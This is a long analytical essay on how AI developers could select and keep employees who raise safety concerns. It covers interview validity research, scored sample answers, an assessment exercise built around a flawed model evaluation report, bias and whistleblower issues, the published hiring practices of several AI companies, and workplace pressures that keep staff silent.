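Even .42 may be too high for interviews. *Are Job Interviews Failing Us?* (2024), a summary on the trade site Recruiting News Network of a newer meta-analysis by Wingate, Bourdage and Steel (2025), *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs*, reports that interviews explain about 9% of the variation in performance. That corresponds to a validity of about .30, which is still useful, although the site concludes that interviews do not predict performance. The summary also reports that interviews predicted conduct beyond a person's own tasks about as well as they predicted performance on those tasks, which is mildly encouraging for an employer who wants staff who speak up.

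All these figures relate to overall job performance, which researchers usually measure by asking supervisors. A supervisor may give a poor rating to an employee who went over his head, even if she was right to do so. A tool could therefore predict performance ratings well but be little help in identifying people who raise concerns, or even favour people who don't. Hough and Oswald similarly argue in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence* that designers of selection systems need to match the measure to the conduct they want to predict.

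Integrity tests are a reasonable way to screen for theft, but it is doubtful that they identify people who will challenge a release. Hollwitz (1998), in *Investigations of a structured interview for pre-employment integrity screening*, compared two structured integrity interviews with a written integrity test and concluded that all three reflected conscientiousness. Conscientious employees can be relied on to follow rules, but raising a concern sometimes means resisting an instruction.

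Written judgement tests are cheap enough to give to every applicant. Martín-Raugh, Gallegos and colleagues discuss the simplest kind in *The Validity of Single-Response Situational Judgment Tests*. The candidate reads one edited incident and evaluates it. A developer could describe an engineer who takes a settled dispute to the board and ask how sensible that was. The developer would learn something about the candidate's judgement from the answer, but almost nothing about whether she would speak up in a meeting.

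### Past-behaviour and situational questions compared

The closest evidence on the two question types comes from research on *organisational citizenship*, meaning helpful conduct that goes beyond a person's job description. *Criterion-Related Validity of the Situational and Patterned Behavior Description Interviews* (Latham and Skarlicki, 1995) tested both types on 47 university faculty members and compared their scores with peer ratings. Scores on the situational questions correlated at .50 with conduct that helped the organisation and at .30 with conduct that helped individuals. Scores on the past-behaviour questions did not correlate significantly with either.

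These results suggest that situational questions can sometimes rank candidates in roughly the right order, even if people overestimate how often they will act. But 47 people are too few to be sure. Allowing for chance, the true correlation could be anywhere from about .25 to .69, given the observed .50. If the past-behaviour questions had a true validity of .30, a study of this size would fail to detect it almost half the time.

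A later, larger study found that past-behaviour questions do work. For *Who will go the extra mile?* (2020), Heimann, Ingold and colleagues interviewed 223 employees in a simulated selection process, using past-behaviour questions designed to measure five broad personality traits. Supervisors rated 200 of the employees on three kinds of citizenship, including initiative, which means keeping informed about the organisation and suggesting changes to it. Interview scores for openness and intellect correlated with initiative at .30, but those for conscientiousness correlated at only .11, which could be chance.

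That kind of initiative is closer to making suggestions than to giving warnings, and the employees were not competing for a real job. The study can still help decide how long an interview should be. The correlations between three of the traits and the kinds of citizenship they should predict ranged from .15 to .27 with one question per trait, and from .22 to .30 with three. An interviewer should therefore ask about two or three separate episodes, even if that leaves less time for other subjects.

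According to OPM's *Structured Interviews* web page, past-behaviour questions have shown higher validity in highly complex work, such as professional and managerial jobs. That would include most research posts at an AI developer. Past-behaviour questions also produce claims that an employer can check, which situational questions do not. A sensible interview would rely mainly on past-behaviour questions and add one situational question for everyone, so that candidates with little work experience have something to answer.

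### A sample question with scored answers

OPM advises using superlatives such as "most" or "worst" in these questions, because they prompt the candidate to describe a specific incident. For a technical post at an AI developer, an interviewer might ask, "Tell me about the most serious time you thought a piece of work was unsafe or its results were misleading, and the person in charge disagreed. What did you do?"

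Every candidate then gets the same follow-up questions, or *probes*:

- What did you know at the time, and how sure were you?
- Whom did you tell, and what could that person do about it?
- What did it cost you, or what did you expect it to cost?
- What did you do after the refusal?
- What would have persuaded you to drop it?

The last probe helps tell a persistent person from a stubborn one. Someone who cannot name any evidence that would have changed her mind may have been right that time, but she is likely to raise false alarms.

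The following invented answers all concern software that helps doctors read scans. In each, the candidate suspects that the accuracy figures are too high because some test scans were also in the data used to build the software.

This answer would score 1: "The numbers looked wrong to me from the start. I said so to a couple of friends on the team, and they agreed. But the project lead had a temper and everyone was exhausted, so we let it go. A year later it came out that I had been right."

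This answer scores 3: "I found about 20 scans that were in both sets, and I showed them to the project lead. He said the launch date was fixed and we would clean up the data for the next version. I wasn't happy, but I had told him clearly and it was his decision."

The following answer scores 5. "I found 500 duplicates among the 1,000 test scans. When I took them out, accuracy fell from 94% to 88%. The project lead wanted to fix it after launch. I said that wouldn't help the patients we scanned before the fix, and I told him I would raise it with the head of clinical safety. I sent her one page, which said I couldn't tell whether 88% was still good enough. She delayed the launch at one hospital and let the rest go ahead with a warning. I had wanted to delay all of them, but she had gone through the numbers and her reasons made sense, so I didn't push further. The lead kept me out of planning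 meetings for about a month."

The first candidate was right about the danger but gets the lowest score because she told nobody who could act. The second did what many employers would call raising a concern, but she accepted a reply that did nothing for patients in the meantime. The third gets full marks, even though she lost part of the argument, because she told the lead what she was going to do, admitted what she didn't know and stopped when she got a proper answer.

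Each interviewer should score the answer alone before discussing it. OPM describes panels in which members rate candidates separately and then talk through any large differences. If the most senior person gives an opinion first, the others may just agree. The model answers are only a guide, since real episodes will not match them exactly. A trial run on a few current employees will show which probes confuse people.

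### An exercise with a planted flaw

An interview depends on the candidate's own account, so it is useful to add an exercise. The exercise below is for people applying to test AI models and takes 45 minutes.

The candidate receives a four-page report on whether a model can break into computer systems. The model succeeded at 8 of 50 tasks, or 16%, and the company's limit for release is 20%. She has to write a short summary for the release committee, which will make its decision as soon as the exercise ends. She can find the flaw by reading a log at the back of the report. In 15 of the 50 runs, the connection failed before the model could start, and the report counts those runs as failures by the model. Without them, the model succeeded at 8 of 35 tasks, or 23%.

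After 20 minutes, any candidate who has not mentioned the failed connections gets a note about them from a "junior evaluator". At 25 minutes, a member of staff playing a senior colleague comes in and asks the candidate to send the summary. If she objects, he replies from a script that connections fail in every round of testing, that it evens out, and that the team can repeat the runs after launch. If she objects again, he says he has already told the committee that the model passed. She has a contact sheet with addresses for the head of testing and the committee's secretary, and the assessor receives any message she sends to either of them.

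The note from the junior evaluator lets an assessor tell a candidate who missed the flaw from one who saw it and gave in. One score covers whether the candidate found the flaw and understood it. She should conclude that the test does not show the model to be under the limit, because with only 35 valid runs its true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 39%. A candidate who declares the model dangerous has overstated her case. A good candidate also sees that the failures do not "even out", because counting them as the model's failures can only lower its score.

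The other score covers what she did about it. A candidate gets full marks if she makes sure the committee has the corrected figure before it decides, whether she puts it in the summary or writes to the secretary. She gets a low mark if she mentions "some technical issues" and sends the summary as asked, because nobody would delay a release after reading that phrase.

A second, shorter report should contain something that looks odd but has a good explanation in the notes, so that candidates can't score highly by objecting to everything. For example, the success rate might double halfway through because the team switched to easier tasks, as planned. A candidate who asks about this and accepts the explanation has done well, and one who tries to stop the release loses marks.

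The main weakness of the exercise is that a candidate risks nothing by objecting. Unlike the students in the Amsterdam experiment, she knows that someone is testing her, and she may guess that the employer wants to see her object. Full marks are therefore weak evidence of courage. Giving in is somewhat more informative, because she had the flaw in front of her and no real career at stake, though nerves or deference to a future employer could also explain it. Sackett and colleagues add that work samples do not suit jobs whose skills people learn after being hired. A developer hiring trainees would need a version that requires no technical knowledge.

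### References that check the story

In a structured reference, the employer asks every referee the same questions and scores the replies on the same scale as the interview. Sackett and colleagues' table has no figure for references, so the case for them rests on indirect evidence. *Enhancing Personality Assessment in the Selection Context* (Schröder, Heimann and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which other people's descriptions of someone's personality predicted performance better than the person's own. But candidates choose referees who like them, which probably removes part of that advantage.

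General praise is of little use, so the caller should ask about the episode the candidate described, without revealing her account of it. Suitable questions include "Can you tell me about a time she disagreed with a decision?", "What did she do when the answer was no?" and "How did she behave when she turned out to be wrong?" A colleague who watched the argument is often a better witness than the manager who lost it. If the manager calls her difficult, the caller should ask what she did and score her on that.

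A missing reference should not count against a candidate, because many companies confirm only job titles and dates, and some candidates cannot name a referee without revealing to their employer that they want to leave.

### Faking and coaching

Once applicants learn that a developer asks about dissent, they will prepare stories of dissent. Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014) review research on structured interviews and report that almost all applicants try to manage the impression they make. Self-promotion had the strongest correlation with interview scores, at .26. Applicants promoted themselves more when answering past-behaviour questions, which is natural because those questions ask them to describe what they have done. Outright deception was more common in answers to situational questions. More structure helps only partly, as in one analysis the correlation between impression management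 and interview scores fell from .27 in loosely structured interviews to .17 in highly structured ones.

Interviews seem to be harder to fake than questionnaires. *Structured Interviewing for OCB* (Allen, Facteau and Facteau, 2004) found that people who tried to fake a structured interview about organisational citizenship could not raise their scores. In a plan for a study, which has no results of its own, Schröder and colleagues suggest that past-behaviour interviews may be harder to fake because a liar has to invent an episode quickly, appear truthful while telling it and prepare for the next question, whereas the choices on a written test often reveal the answer the employer wants. This assumes that the candidate invents the story on the spot. Someone who rehearsed it beforehand, perhaps with a chatbot's help, has a much easier task.

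Follow-up questions are the best defence against rehearsed stories. A person who lived through an argument can usually say what the other side's best point was or what she nearly did instead, and the details fit together. An invented story tends to have a clear beginning and a heroic end. Vague answers alone don't show that a story is invented, because honest people forget. Interviewers should also tell candidates in advance that they will ask referees about the episode. Levashina and colleagues report that fewer applicants try to manage impressions in interviews for promotion, and suggest this is because the employer can easily check what they say.

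It is less clear how much to tell candidates about the interview beforehand. Several studies in the review found that applicants score higher when they know what an interview is measuring, partly because they can recall better examples, and one found that telling them also improved validity. But another found that an applicant's skill at guessing what interviewers want was related to her score, which is a reason not to tell them. For this subject the argument for telling them seems stronger, because many people do not think of a quiet objection as an achievement and won't remember it under pressure. A developer can tell everyone a few days ahead that it will ask about a serious disagreement at work, without sharing the scoring scale or follow-up questions. Former applicants may post the questions online anyway, so it should rewrite the exercise between hiring rounds.

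### Candidates with no episode to describe

Occasions to raise a serious safety concern are rare, so some candidates will truthfully have none to describe, and they should not score 1 for that. The interviewer should widen the question to any flawed result, unfair decision or risky plan, including one at a university or in voluntary work. If the candidate still has no example, the interviewer should record "no evidence" and give more weight to the situational question and the exercise.

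Sackett and colleagues say that existing research does not show whether structured interviews predict job performance as well for inexperienced applicants as for experienced ones. An employer should therefore put less trust in a new graduate's score, high or low.

### Confidential details

The best answers from candidates who have worked at other AI companies will often involve those companies' secrets. If a candidate reveals a rival's secrets in an interview, both she and the developer may face legal claims. The interviewer should ask her beforehand to leave out names, product details and anything about how a system works. The follow-up questions are about what she knew, whom she told and what she did next, and she can usually answer them in general terms, such as "I thought a test was too short, my manager disagreed, and I wrote to his manager."

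If a candidate starts to describe a confidential design, the interviewer should stop her. A candidate who says "I can't go into that" should not lose marks, since she is showing the discretion that the developer will want from her later. One who keeps revealing secrets after a warning gives the developer a legitimate reason to worry.

### Cultural bias

Interviewers can easily mistake a confrontational manner for courage. In some workplaces and cultures, a junior employee who contradicts her manager in a meeting embarrasses them both, and it is more effective to raise the concern privately or through a respected colleague. The scale should give these approaches as much credit as a public objection, as long as the message was clear and reached someone who could act on it. Interviewers also need to ask what the candidate stood to lose, because someone whose right to stay in the country depends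 on her employer takes a greater risk by sending a polite email than a well-known professor does by objecting loudly.

Structured interviews reduce differences in scores between groups but may not remove them. Levashina and colleagues cite an analysis of 31 studies in which Black and Hispanic applicants scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below white applicants. The gap was smaller in highly structured interviews than in loosely structured ones, and smaller for questions about past behaviour (0.10) than for questions about hypothetical situations (0.20). In their own analysis of later studies of structured interviews, they found almost no difference by race or sex. They suggest that interviewers who score each answer as they go are less prone to bias than those who score everything at the end.

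The exercise needs closer monitoring than the interview. Sackett and colleagues report an average gap of 0.67 standard deviations between white and Black people's scores on work samples, compared with 0.23 on structured interviews, although some of their comparisons did not involve job applicants. A developer should check whether some groups do worse on its exercise, and whether the cause is something irrelevant, such as how fast a person reads English.

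### Candidates who have blown the whistle

A candidate may answer the question by describing how she reported her last employer to a regulator. If the developer then rejects her, she may suspect, perhaps correctly, that the report was the reason. Whistleblower laws differ in whether they protect job applicants as well as employees, so a developer needs legal advice for each place where it hires. Holding the report against her would also defeat the purpose of the interview.

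If a candidate has reported an employer to a regulator, interviewers should score that episode by the same standard as any other. They can ask what she knew, whether anyone inside the company could have acted, and why she chose to go to the regulator. Going there immediately may have been sensible if the danger was urgent or her manager had caused it. Interviewers should not ask every candidate whether she has ever reported an employer, because the answer identifies whistleblowers without showing how good their judgment was. They should also be cautious about a bad reference from a company the candidate reported.

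Written scores also help a developer defend a rejection. OPM warns that unstructured interviews invite legal challenges and advises employers to document how they developed the questions. If a developer can show that it scored a whistleblower's answers on the same scale as everyone else's and rejected her for weak programming, it is in a much better position than one whose interviewers wrote "not a team player". Someone outside the hiring team should read the file before the developer rejects a candidate who has described blowing the whistle.

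### How much better the new staff would be

The gain from screening depends on three numbers: the share of people who would speak up if the employer did not screen for it (the *base rate*), the validity of the screening, and the share of applicants the employer hires.

Suppose, for illustration, that the base rate is 30%. This assumed figure lies between the 9% of Amsterdam students who reported the unethical study and the roughly 57% of US federal employees who reported wrongdoing they had seen. Suppose also that people's readiness to speak up and their scores both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions.

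| Share of applicants hired | Validity | Share of those hired who would speak up |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0 | 30% |
| One in two | .25 | 37% |
| One in five | .25 | 43% |
| One in ten | .25 | 46% |
| One in five | .40 | 51% |

A validity of .25 is a reasonable guess, given the correlations of .22 to .30 that Heimann and colleagues found with helpful conduct. A validity of .40 is optimistic, because it would mean predicting who raises concerns roughly as well as structured interviews predict job performance.

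Suppose 30 of 100 applicants would speak up, and a developer fills 20 posts using an assessment with a validity of .25. About nine of the people hired would speak up, compared with six if it hired at random, and the other 11 would keep quiet. The developer would also have turned away about 21 of the 30 applicants who would have spoken up, so a rejection is weak evidence about a person's courage. Better questions help more than a larger pool. Doubling the number of applicants for each post, from five to ten, raises the share of hires who would speak up from 43% to 46%. Raising the validity to .40 instead raises it to 51%.

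In practice the gain may be nearer to the figure for choosing one candidate out of two, because a developer hires mainly for technical skill and may have only two qualified finalists for each post.

A modest increase in each employee's chance of speaking up matters more when several employees see the same danger. If three employees decide independently and each has a 30% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is about 66%. If each has a 43% chance, it rises to about 81%. But employees on one team do not decide independently, because the same manager or deadline can keep all three from speaking up.

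## What AI developers ask candidates now

Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI to testing whether a candidate will raise a safety concern, because it asks every candidate about a moral quandary they have faced. OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they want people who care about safety, but their published questions and advice are mostly about skill, initiative and results. xAI advertises an almost entirely technical hiring process. No public evidence shows that any of these companies' interviews predict who will raise a safety concern.

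### The Anthropic culture interview

Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee nominated for the task, according to Axios' *Scoop*, published in August 2026. One applicant recalled being asked how they would react if Anthropic gave up on AI because of the dangers and its stock fell to zero as a result. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe how they handled a moral quandary.

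A former employee told Axios that Anthropic suggests questions to its interviewers but doesn't fully script them. That could explain why some applicants remember a question about a stock crash, while others remember a more general one about safety decisions that might reduce revenue.

Accounts differ on when the stock question began. Two former employees said it was not previously part of the process. Posts on Blind, a website where people discuss employers anonymously, suggest that interviewers were asking it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said in a video from about 2024 that the company had held a culture interview "since day one". These accounts could all be true if the interview is older than the stock question. Some interviewers may also never have chosen that question.

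Anthropic has an obvious reason to ask about money. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company hopes to be valued at $2 trillion when it first sells shares to the public, and has more than 2,500 employees. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has questioned whether newer staff are joining for the right reasons. Anthropic therefore seems to use the stock question to find out who is joining for the money, not who would object to a dangerous release.

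Other details come from weaker sources. The blog post *I failed my Anthropic interview* describes a one-hour culture session and says Anthropic asked the applicant's referees for written feedback before the interviews had finished. Exponent, which sells interview preparation, says in its *Anthropic culture guide* that interviewers often spend several minutes on follow-up questions about a single answer. Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* tells applicants that they will be asked about their experience and motivation, but it doesn't mention a culture interview.

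### What the stock question can measure

Any candidate who has read about Anthropic can guess which attitude the company prefers when it asks the stock question. *En las entrevistas de Anthropic preguntan qué harías*, a commentary from the Spanish technology site Xataka, points out that saying yes is easy in an interview and much harder once the shares are trading and a rival offers double the pay.

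Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidates would support the decision to stop, even at the cost of their shares. If 90% of them and 80% of the other candidates give the answer Anthropic wants, hearing that answer raises the chance that a candidate would support the decision only from 50% to 53%. A third of the candidates who give the unwelcome answer would also support the decision.

People in that last group might give the wrong answer because the question, as the applicant recalled it, is about feelings. A person can be miserable about losing a fortune and still think the company was right to stop. One writer on Blind reported telling the interviewer they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and wanted to do the most good while building a sustainable business. The writer thought the interviewer disliked the answer. This is one anonymous person's impression, but if Anthropic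 does mark such answers down, it penalises candidates for telling someone with power over them something unwelcome, which is very close to what a developer needs its staff to do.

Even a sincere answer reveals little about whether someone would raise a concern. In the imagined case, the leaders have already chosen safety, and the employee only has to accept their decision. Speaking up takes courage when the leaders have chosen to go ahead and she thinks they are wrong. A more useful version would be, "A model has failed a safety test, the company plans to release it anyway, and the release will probably double the value of your shares. What do you do that day?" Candidates could still guess the preferred answer, but an interviewer could score them on whom they would tell and what they would do after a refusal.

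The question may be worth keeping as a warning to candidates that a safety decision could make their shares worthless. Some of those who couldn't accept this may withdraw, and staff who have heard the warning might be less inclined to fight such a decision later.

### What the quandary question can measure

The question about a moral quandary is better because it asks what the candidate did. An interviewer can probe the answer for details and check it with a referee. If Exponent is right about the long follow-ups, Anthropic already uses the best defence against rehearsed stories. It may need that defence, since some candidates spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, according to Fore.

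Many moral quandaries don't require contradicting anyone senior. A candidate could describe how carefully she decided whether to report a friend for cheating, or whether to take a job far from a sick parent. To learn how she raises concerns, the interviewer needs an example in which somebody with authority disagreed with her and she had something to lose.

The loose script is another weakness. If one candidate describes a dilemma at work and another spends the hour on hypothetical questions about revenue, interviewers can't fairly compare them. Axios doesn't mention a written scoring scale. Without one, an interviewer may prefer the candidate whose moral views are closest to her own.

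Anthropic is large enough to test whether either question works. If interview scores had a correlation of .25 with what employees did when they saw a problem, the company would need both pieces of information for about 120 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the link. If one employee in ten saw a serious problem each year, roughly the rate at which US federal employees saw wrongdoing, Anthropic would need a year's records on about 1,200 staff. The number needed would actually be higher, because scores vary less among the people Anthropic hires than among all applicants.

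### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

OpenAI's *Interview guide* tells candidates to expect a consistent process with four to six hours of final interviews. It says the company cares about collaboration, communication, openness to feedback, and alignment with its mission and values. Openness to feedback mostly means taking criticism well, which a person can do without ever offering criticism.

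In OpenAI's public talk *Careers at the Frontier* (2025), Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then the company's head of recruiting, said he looked for people who challenge the status quo and act without waiting for permission. He had previously led the team that tests OpenAI's models for catastrophic risks. Candidates with these traits may be quicker to take a concern over a manager's head, but also quicker to skip a safety review.

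Sarah Warkov, who finds and screens candidates, said at a second OpenAI talk that safety is "a huge thing that we look for". However, the sample questions she and a colleague gave were about topics such as the candidate's biggest technical challenge, learning something quickly and coping with a sudden change of plan. None was about a time the candidate had objected to something. OpenAI (2025) advises applicants to show curiosity about the ethical implications of their work and to describe times they went beyond their formal responsibilities. A candidate could describe warning another team, but the advice doesn't suggest this. Interviewers may also ask questions that the company doesn't advertise.

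Google DeepMind tells applicants that many of its interviews ask for past examples and that it assesses everyone on clearly defined criteria. It also encourages them to admit when they are unsure of an answer, which is a good habit in someone who may have to report an ambiguous test result. This is close to the structured interview that the research supports. However, the company asks for examples of achievements, which are unlikely to include a time when the candidate objected to something. It could easily add a question about dissent.

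xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has its technical staff assess applications. In one advertisement, xAI calls the "statement of exceptional work" the most important part. The examples it gives are fixing a critical fault under an impossible deadline, rescuing a failing project or company, and doing something widely considered unfeasible. After that come a 15-minute technical call and technical interviews. According to University of Miami's *Get a job at xAI* (2026), the first call is the closest that the process comes to a behavioural interview, and it doesn't go deep on values.

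The same emphasis appears in xAI's advertisements for safety staff. *AI safety engineer*, a copy on a job board, lists four technical interviews, one on safety. Another copy, FindRoles' *AI engineer safety alignment*, asks for a team player with software skills and experience in evaluating or refining AI models. Candidates who meet these requirements would be able to recognise a danger, but the requirements do little to show whether they would press the matter.

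Meta competes for the same researchers. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes large technology companies such as Meta attracting them with access to thousands of the chips needed to train AI models. These incentives don't show what Meta asks in interviews, so they can't be used to rank it against the others.

### The case for hiring on shared mission

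All four companies with published hiring material ask for some commitment to their purpose. Anthropic tells applicants that everyone is there for the mission. OpenAI's recruiters want people who believe in its mission, and a Google DeepMind employee who refers a friend must be able to vouch that the friend is aligned with the company's mission and values. In one job advertisement, xAI asks for engineers who believe that "truth-seeking AI is the most important and challenging problem".

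This could help a developer hear about danger. Someone who thinks that AI could kill many people has a reason to accept an awkward meeting or a damaged career to report a problem. Someone who thinks the idea is absurd lacks that reason, and may also decide that an odd test result doesn't matter before she even considers reporting it. In the survey of US federal employees, concern for people beyond one's own group had the largest positive link with having reported wrongdoing.

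A stated mission also gives staff a standard to hold the company to. Anthropic tells applicants that "none of us are bystanders" when it comes to the mission. An engineer who objects to a release can quote that line to her manager, who will find it harder to call her disloyal when she is asking the company to do what it said it would do.

The history of OpenAI offers some support for the idea that commitment to making AI safe can turn employees into critics of their employer. Jan Leike, who helped lead its research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Lazzaro recounts that he then joined Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives had founded after leaving over similar worries. But these are famous cases, and nobody can count the colleagues who were equally committed and said nothing.

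### The case against it

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organisations tend to fill up with similar people. In his *attraction-selection-attrition* theory, people apply to organisations that seem to suit them, the organisations choose applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Schneider warned that an organisation of similar people may fail to adapt when its circumstances change.

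Each step is easy to find among AI developers. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, recommends almost no OpenAI jobs outside safety and security, which probably sends some safety-minded applicants elsewhere. Interviews about culture and mission then favour those who agree with the company, and Candela observed that people want to work with "like-minded people". Leike's move is an example of the third step, because he left for a company where more people already shared his objections.

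Colleagues who share the same assumptions may stop noticing that they are assumptions. For example, Anthropic tells applicants that building safe and reliable systems is a shared responsibility "and the market agrees". Staff who all believe that safety is good for business may be slow to recognise when it isn't. Similarly, if everyone at a developer believes that the world is safer when their company stays ahead of less careful rivals, they can use that belief to justify almost any release. The most committed employees then have a principled reason to keep quiet about a fault, because making it public would help those rivals.

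The benefit of hiring braver people can be lost if they all think alike. If three employees each have a 30% chance of speaking up about a danger and decide independently, at least one will speak up about 66% of the time. If each has a 50% chance but they always make the same choice, someone will speak up only 50% of the time. Real teams fall somewhere between full independence and full agreement.

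Sorting also affects the companies that committed people avoid. If these people take only safety jobs at OpenAI, fewer of them will work on its product teams, where somebody may need to notice that a launch is premature.

Developers say they want a variety of perspectives. Anthropic, for example, tells applicants that it strives for a diverse range of them, in a passage encouraging people from underrepresented groups to apply. That is worthwhile, but people from different backgrounds can still agree completely about when to release a model.

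### What would decide between them

The resignations from OpenAI fit both arguments, because committed people objected but also left. Better evidence would have to distinguish caring about the harm AI could do from agreeing with the company's plan for avoiding it. Mission interviews tend to mix the two.

A developer could score new staff on how much they care about harm and how much they agree with its plan, then later record who raised concerns, comparing only people who had seen similar problems. If caring about harm predicts speaking up and agreement with the plan makes no difference, hiring on mission is fairly safe. But if the staff who agree most with the plan speak up least, the developer is using its interviews to select people who are less likely to raise concerns.

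This would still miss how uniformity affects a team, whose members might each be more outspoken than average and yet all overlook the same danger. To test this, a developer could give the same flawed safety report to teams whose members hold similar views and to teams whose members disagree, and count how many of each find and report the flaw. It could also ask staff every year what they think of its release policy and check whether those who disagree with it leave sooner than the rest. If opinions converge while nobody leaves, people are changing their minds or hiding their views, and Schneider's third step is not the cause.

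Until a developer does this, it makes sense to require concern about harm and to welcome disagreement about strategy. An interviewer can test for both by asking, "What do you think we are getting wrong about safety, and what evidence would change your mind?" She should score the reasoning, whether or not she agrees with the conclusion. Candidates will prepare for this question too, but they can't answer it well by praising the company.

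## Pressures that keep staff silent

An employee who raised concerns at her last company may keep quiet at the next one, because the people and pressures around her have changed. She may fear the consequences of speaking up or doubt that it would achieve anything. She is also more likely to stay silent if she defers to senior people, faces tight deadlines or assumes that a colleague will speak. The belief that the company must beat its rivals can have the same effect. Most of these pressures act on a whole team, so they can silence everyone who noticed the same danger.

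### Fear and futility

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that widespread silence is caused more by how an organisation works than by a lack of brave employees. In their account, it starts with managers who dislike criticism from below, assume that management knows best and see disagreement as unhealthy. These managers keep decisions to themselves and give staff few ways to disagree. Employees then tell each other what happened to colleagues who objected, and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous and makes no difference.

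That article presented a theory without data of its own. The same researchers and Patricia Hewlin then interviewed employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and most recalled a concern they had not raised with a superior. Most often, they said they feared being seen as troublemakers or complainers, which would damage relationships they valued. Some expected punishment, and some thought nothing would change. The study was small, and people may find it easier to admit fear than indifference.

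In the survey of US federal employees, too, silence was more clearly associated with worries about loyalty and co-workers than with fear of reprisal. A company that promises never to fire anyone for raising a concern therefore removes only part of the fear, because staff may still worry that colleagues will see them as a nuisance.

Senior staff at AI developers can also fear that speaking up will harm their careers. In October 2025, critics accused OpenAI of intimidation after it sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to small nonprofits that had criticised it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the subpoenas were part of the company's legal dispute with Elon Musk and that it wanted to uncover possible conflicts of interest. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" (Fortune, 2025). He may have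 been exaggerating, and he did speak, but a junior engineer who reads his remark will probably conclude that she has even less protection.

Achiam also warned that abuse of power grows out of many small, borderline choices that "get no pushback", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Fear makes this more likely, because when objecting is risky, people save their objections for something serious enough to justify the risk. A company can then reach a dangerous position through steps that each seemed too minor to object to.

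Staff can also fall silent after seeing how an organisation treated a colleague, which researchers call a *chilling effect*. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a former xAI engineer alleges that the company fired him for complaining about the safety of its chatbot. Such an allegation can frighten employees even if it is false, because most cannot check it and may have valuable shares to lose.

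Futility needs a different remedy from fear, because an employee who feels safe may still decide that raising a concern isn't worth the effort. The security warnings at OpenAI show how that belief can form. They began before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express, and some of the staff who gave them came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", about the risk that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members later that year, after an outsider had broken into OpenAI and taken details about its GPT-4 model.

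OpenAI disputes that it failed to act. A spokeswoman told Reuters that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". OpenAI also says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. One of Reuters' sources said that the executive in charge of a new security effort reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to it in August 2026.

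The OpenAI staff spoke up, and some of them took the matter as high as they could inside the company. Their colleagues may conclude from their experience that warnings change little. A new engineer who finds a security gap and asks whether to report it may hear that people have warned about such gaps for years. Even if the leaders had weighed each warning and had good reasons for their choices, staff who never heard those reasons would draw the same conclusion. Zhang and Haselhuhn found that employees speak up more when they believe leaders can change, which suggests that this conclusion would make the next warning less likely.

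### Psychological safety

*Psychological safety* is a team's shared belief that its members can speak up without being punished or humiliated. *Psychological Safety*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Lance Frazier and colleagues, found that people who feel safer also tend to share more information and do more to learn from mistakes. Most of this research compares people at a single point in time, so it can't show which comes first. Feeling safe may encourage people to speak up, but people who have spoken up without suffering for it will also feel safer.

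For *I Would Speak Up to Live Up to Your Trust*, Song, Peng and Yu (2020) surveyed 244 people in three rounds. They proposed that employees who feel trusted by their supervisor come to see the workplace as safe, and that this leads them to make suggestions and give warnings. The link between feeling safe and giving warnings was stronger among people with a strong *prevention focus*, a tendency to concentrate on duties and on avoiding harm.

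If that result holds at AI companies, a team where people feel unsafe loses much of the benefit of hiring vigilant people, because it discourages warnings from the employees most inclined to look for harm. But the result comes from three rounds of surveys, not an experiment in which the researchers controlled who felt trusted.

Even on a team with high psychological safety, people may stay silent because they assume a colleague has already reported the problem, or because no one has time to check it.

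### Deference to rank

In a randomized experiment reported in *The Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Maria Salazar and colleagues placed trainees in a simulated operation with a senior surgeon who was secretly following a script. The surgeon encouraged some trainees to speak up and discouraged others. When the surgeon later made a mistake, those who had been encouraged were much more likely to challenge it.

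The trainees were assigned at random, so their personalities are unlikely to explain the difference. The surgeon's manner led some people to speak up who would otherwise have kept quiet. The trainees had no real patient and no lasting relationship with the surgeon, so the effect in a hospital might be smaller, or it might grow as the same surgeon discourages people day after day. At an AI developer, the person who chairs a release meeting has a similar influence. An evaluator who hears "we've been through all this" early in the meeting will find it harder to mention an odd result later.

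Staff may stay silent even when their manager is pleasant. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) used interviews and surveys to identify unspoken rules that people follow when deciding whether to speak to someone above them. People often learn these rules from earlier experiences with authority and apply them without checking whether they fit their current boss. The table gives the five rules, with an invented example of how each could silence an evaluator at an AI developer.

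| Unspoken rule | What an evaluator who follows it might do |
|---|---|
| The boss will take criticism of current practice personally | Not question a test that her manager designed |
| Speak only with solid data or a complete solution | Keep gathering evidence until after the release |
| Never go over the boss's head | Treat her manager's refusal as final |
| Never embarrass the boss in front of others | Say nothing in the one meeting where people could stop the release |
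| Speaking up damages a career | Leave it to someone with less to lose |

Each rule makes some sense, since evidence makes a concern more useful and a private word is often kinder than a public objection. The rules do harm when people apply them to a danger that is urgent or still uncertain. A manager who says "tell me before you're sure" directly contradicts the second rule, while "my door is always open" doesn't contradict any of them.

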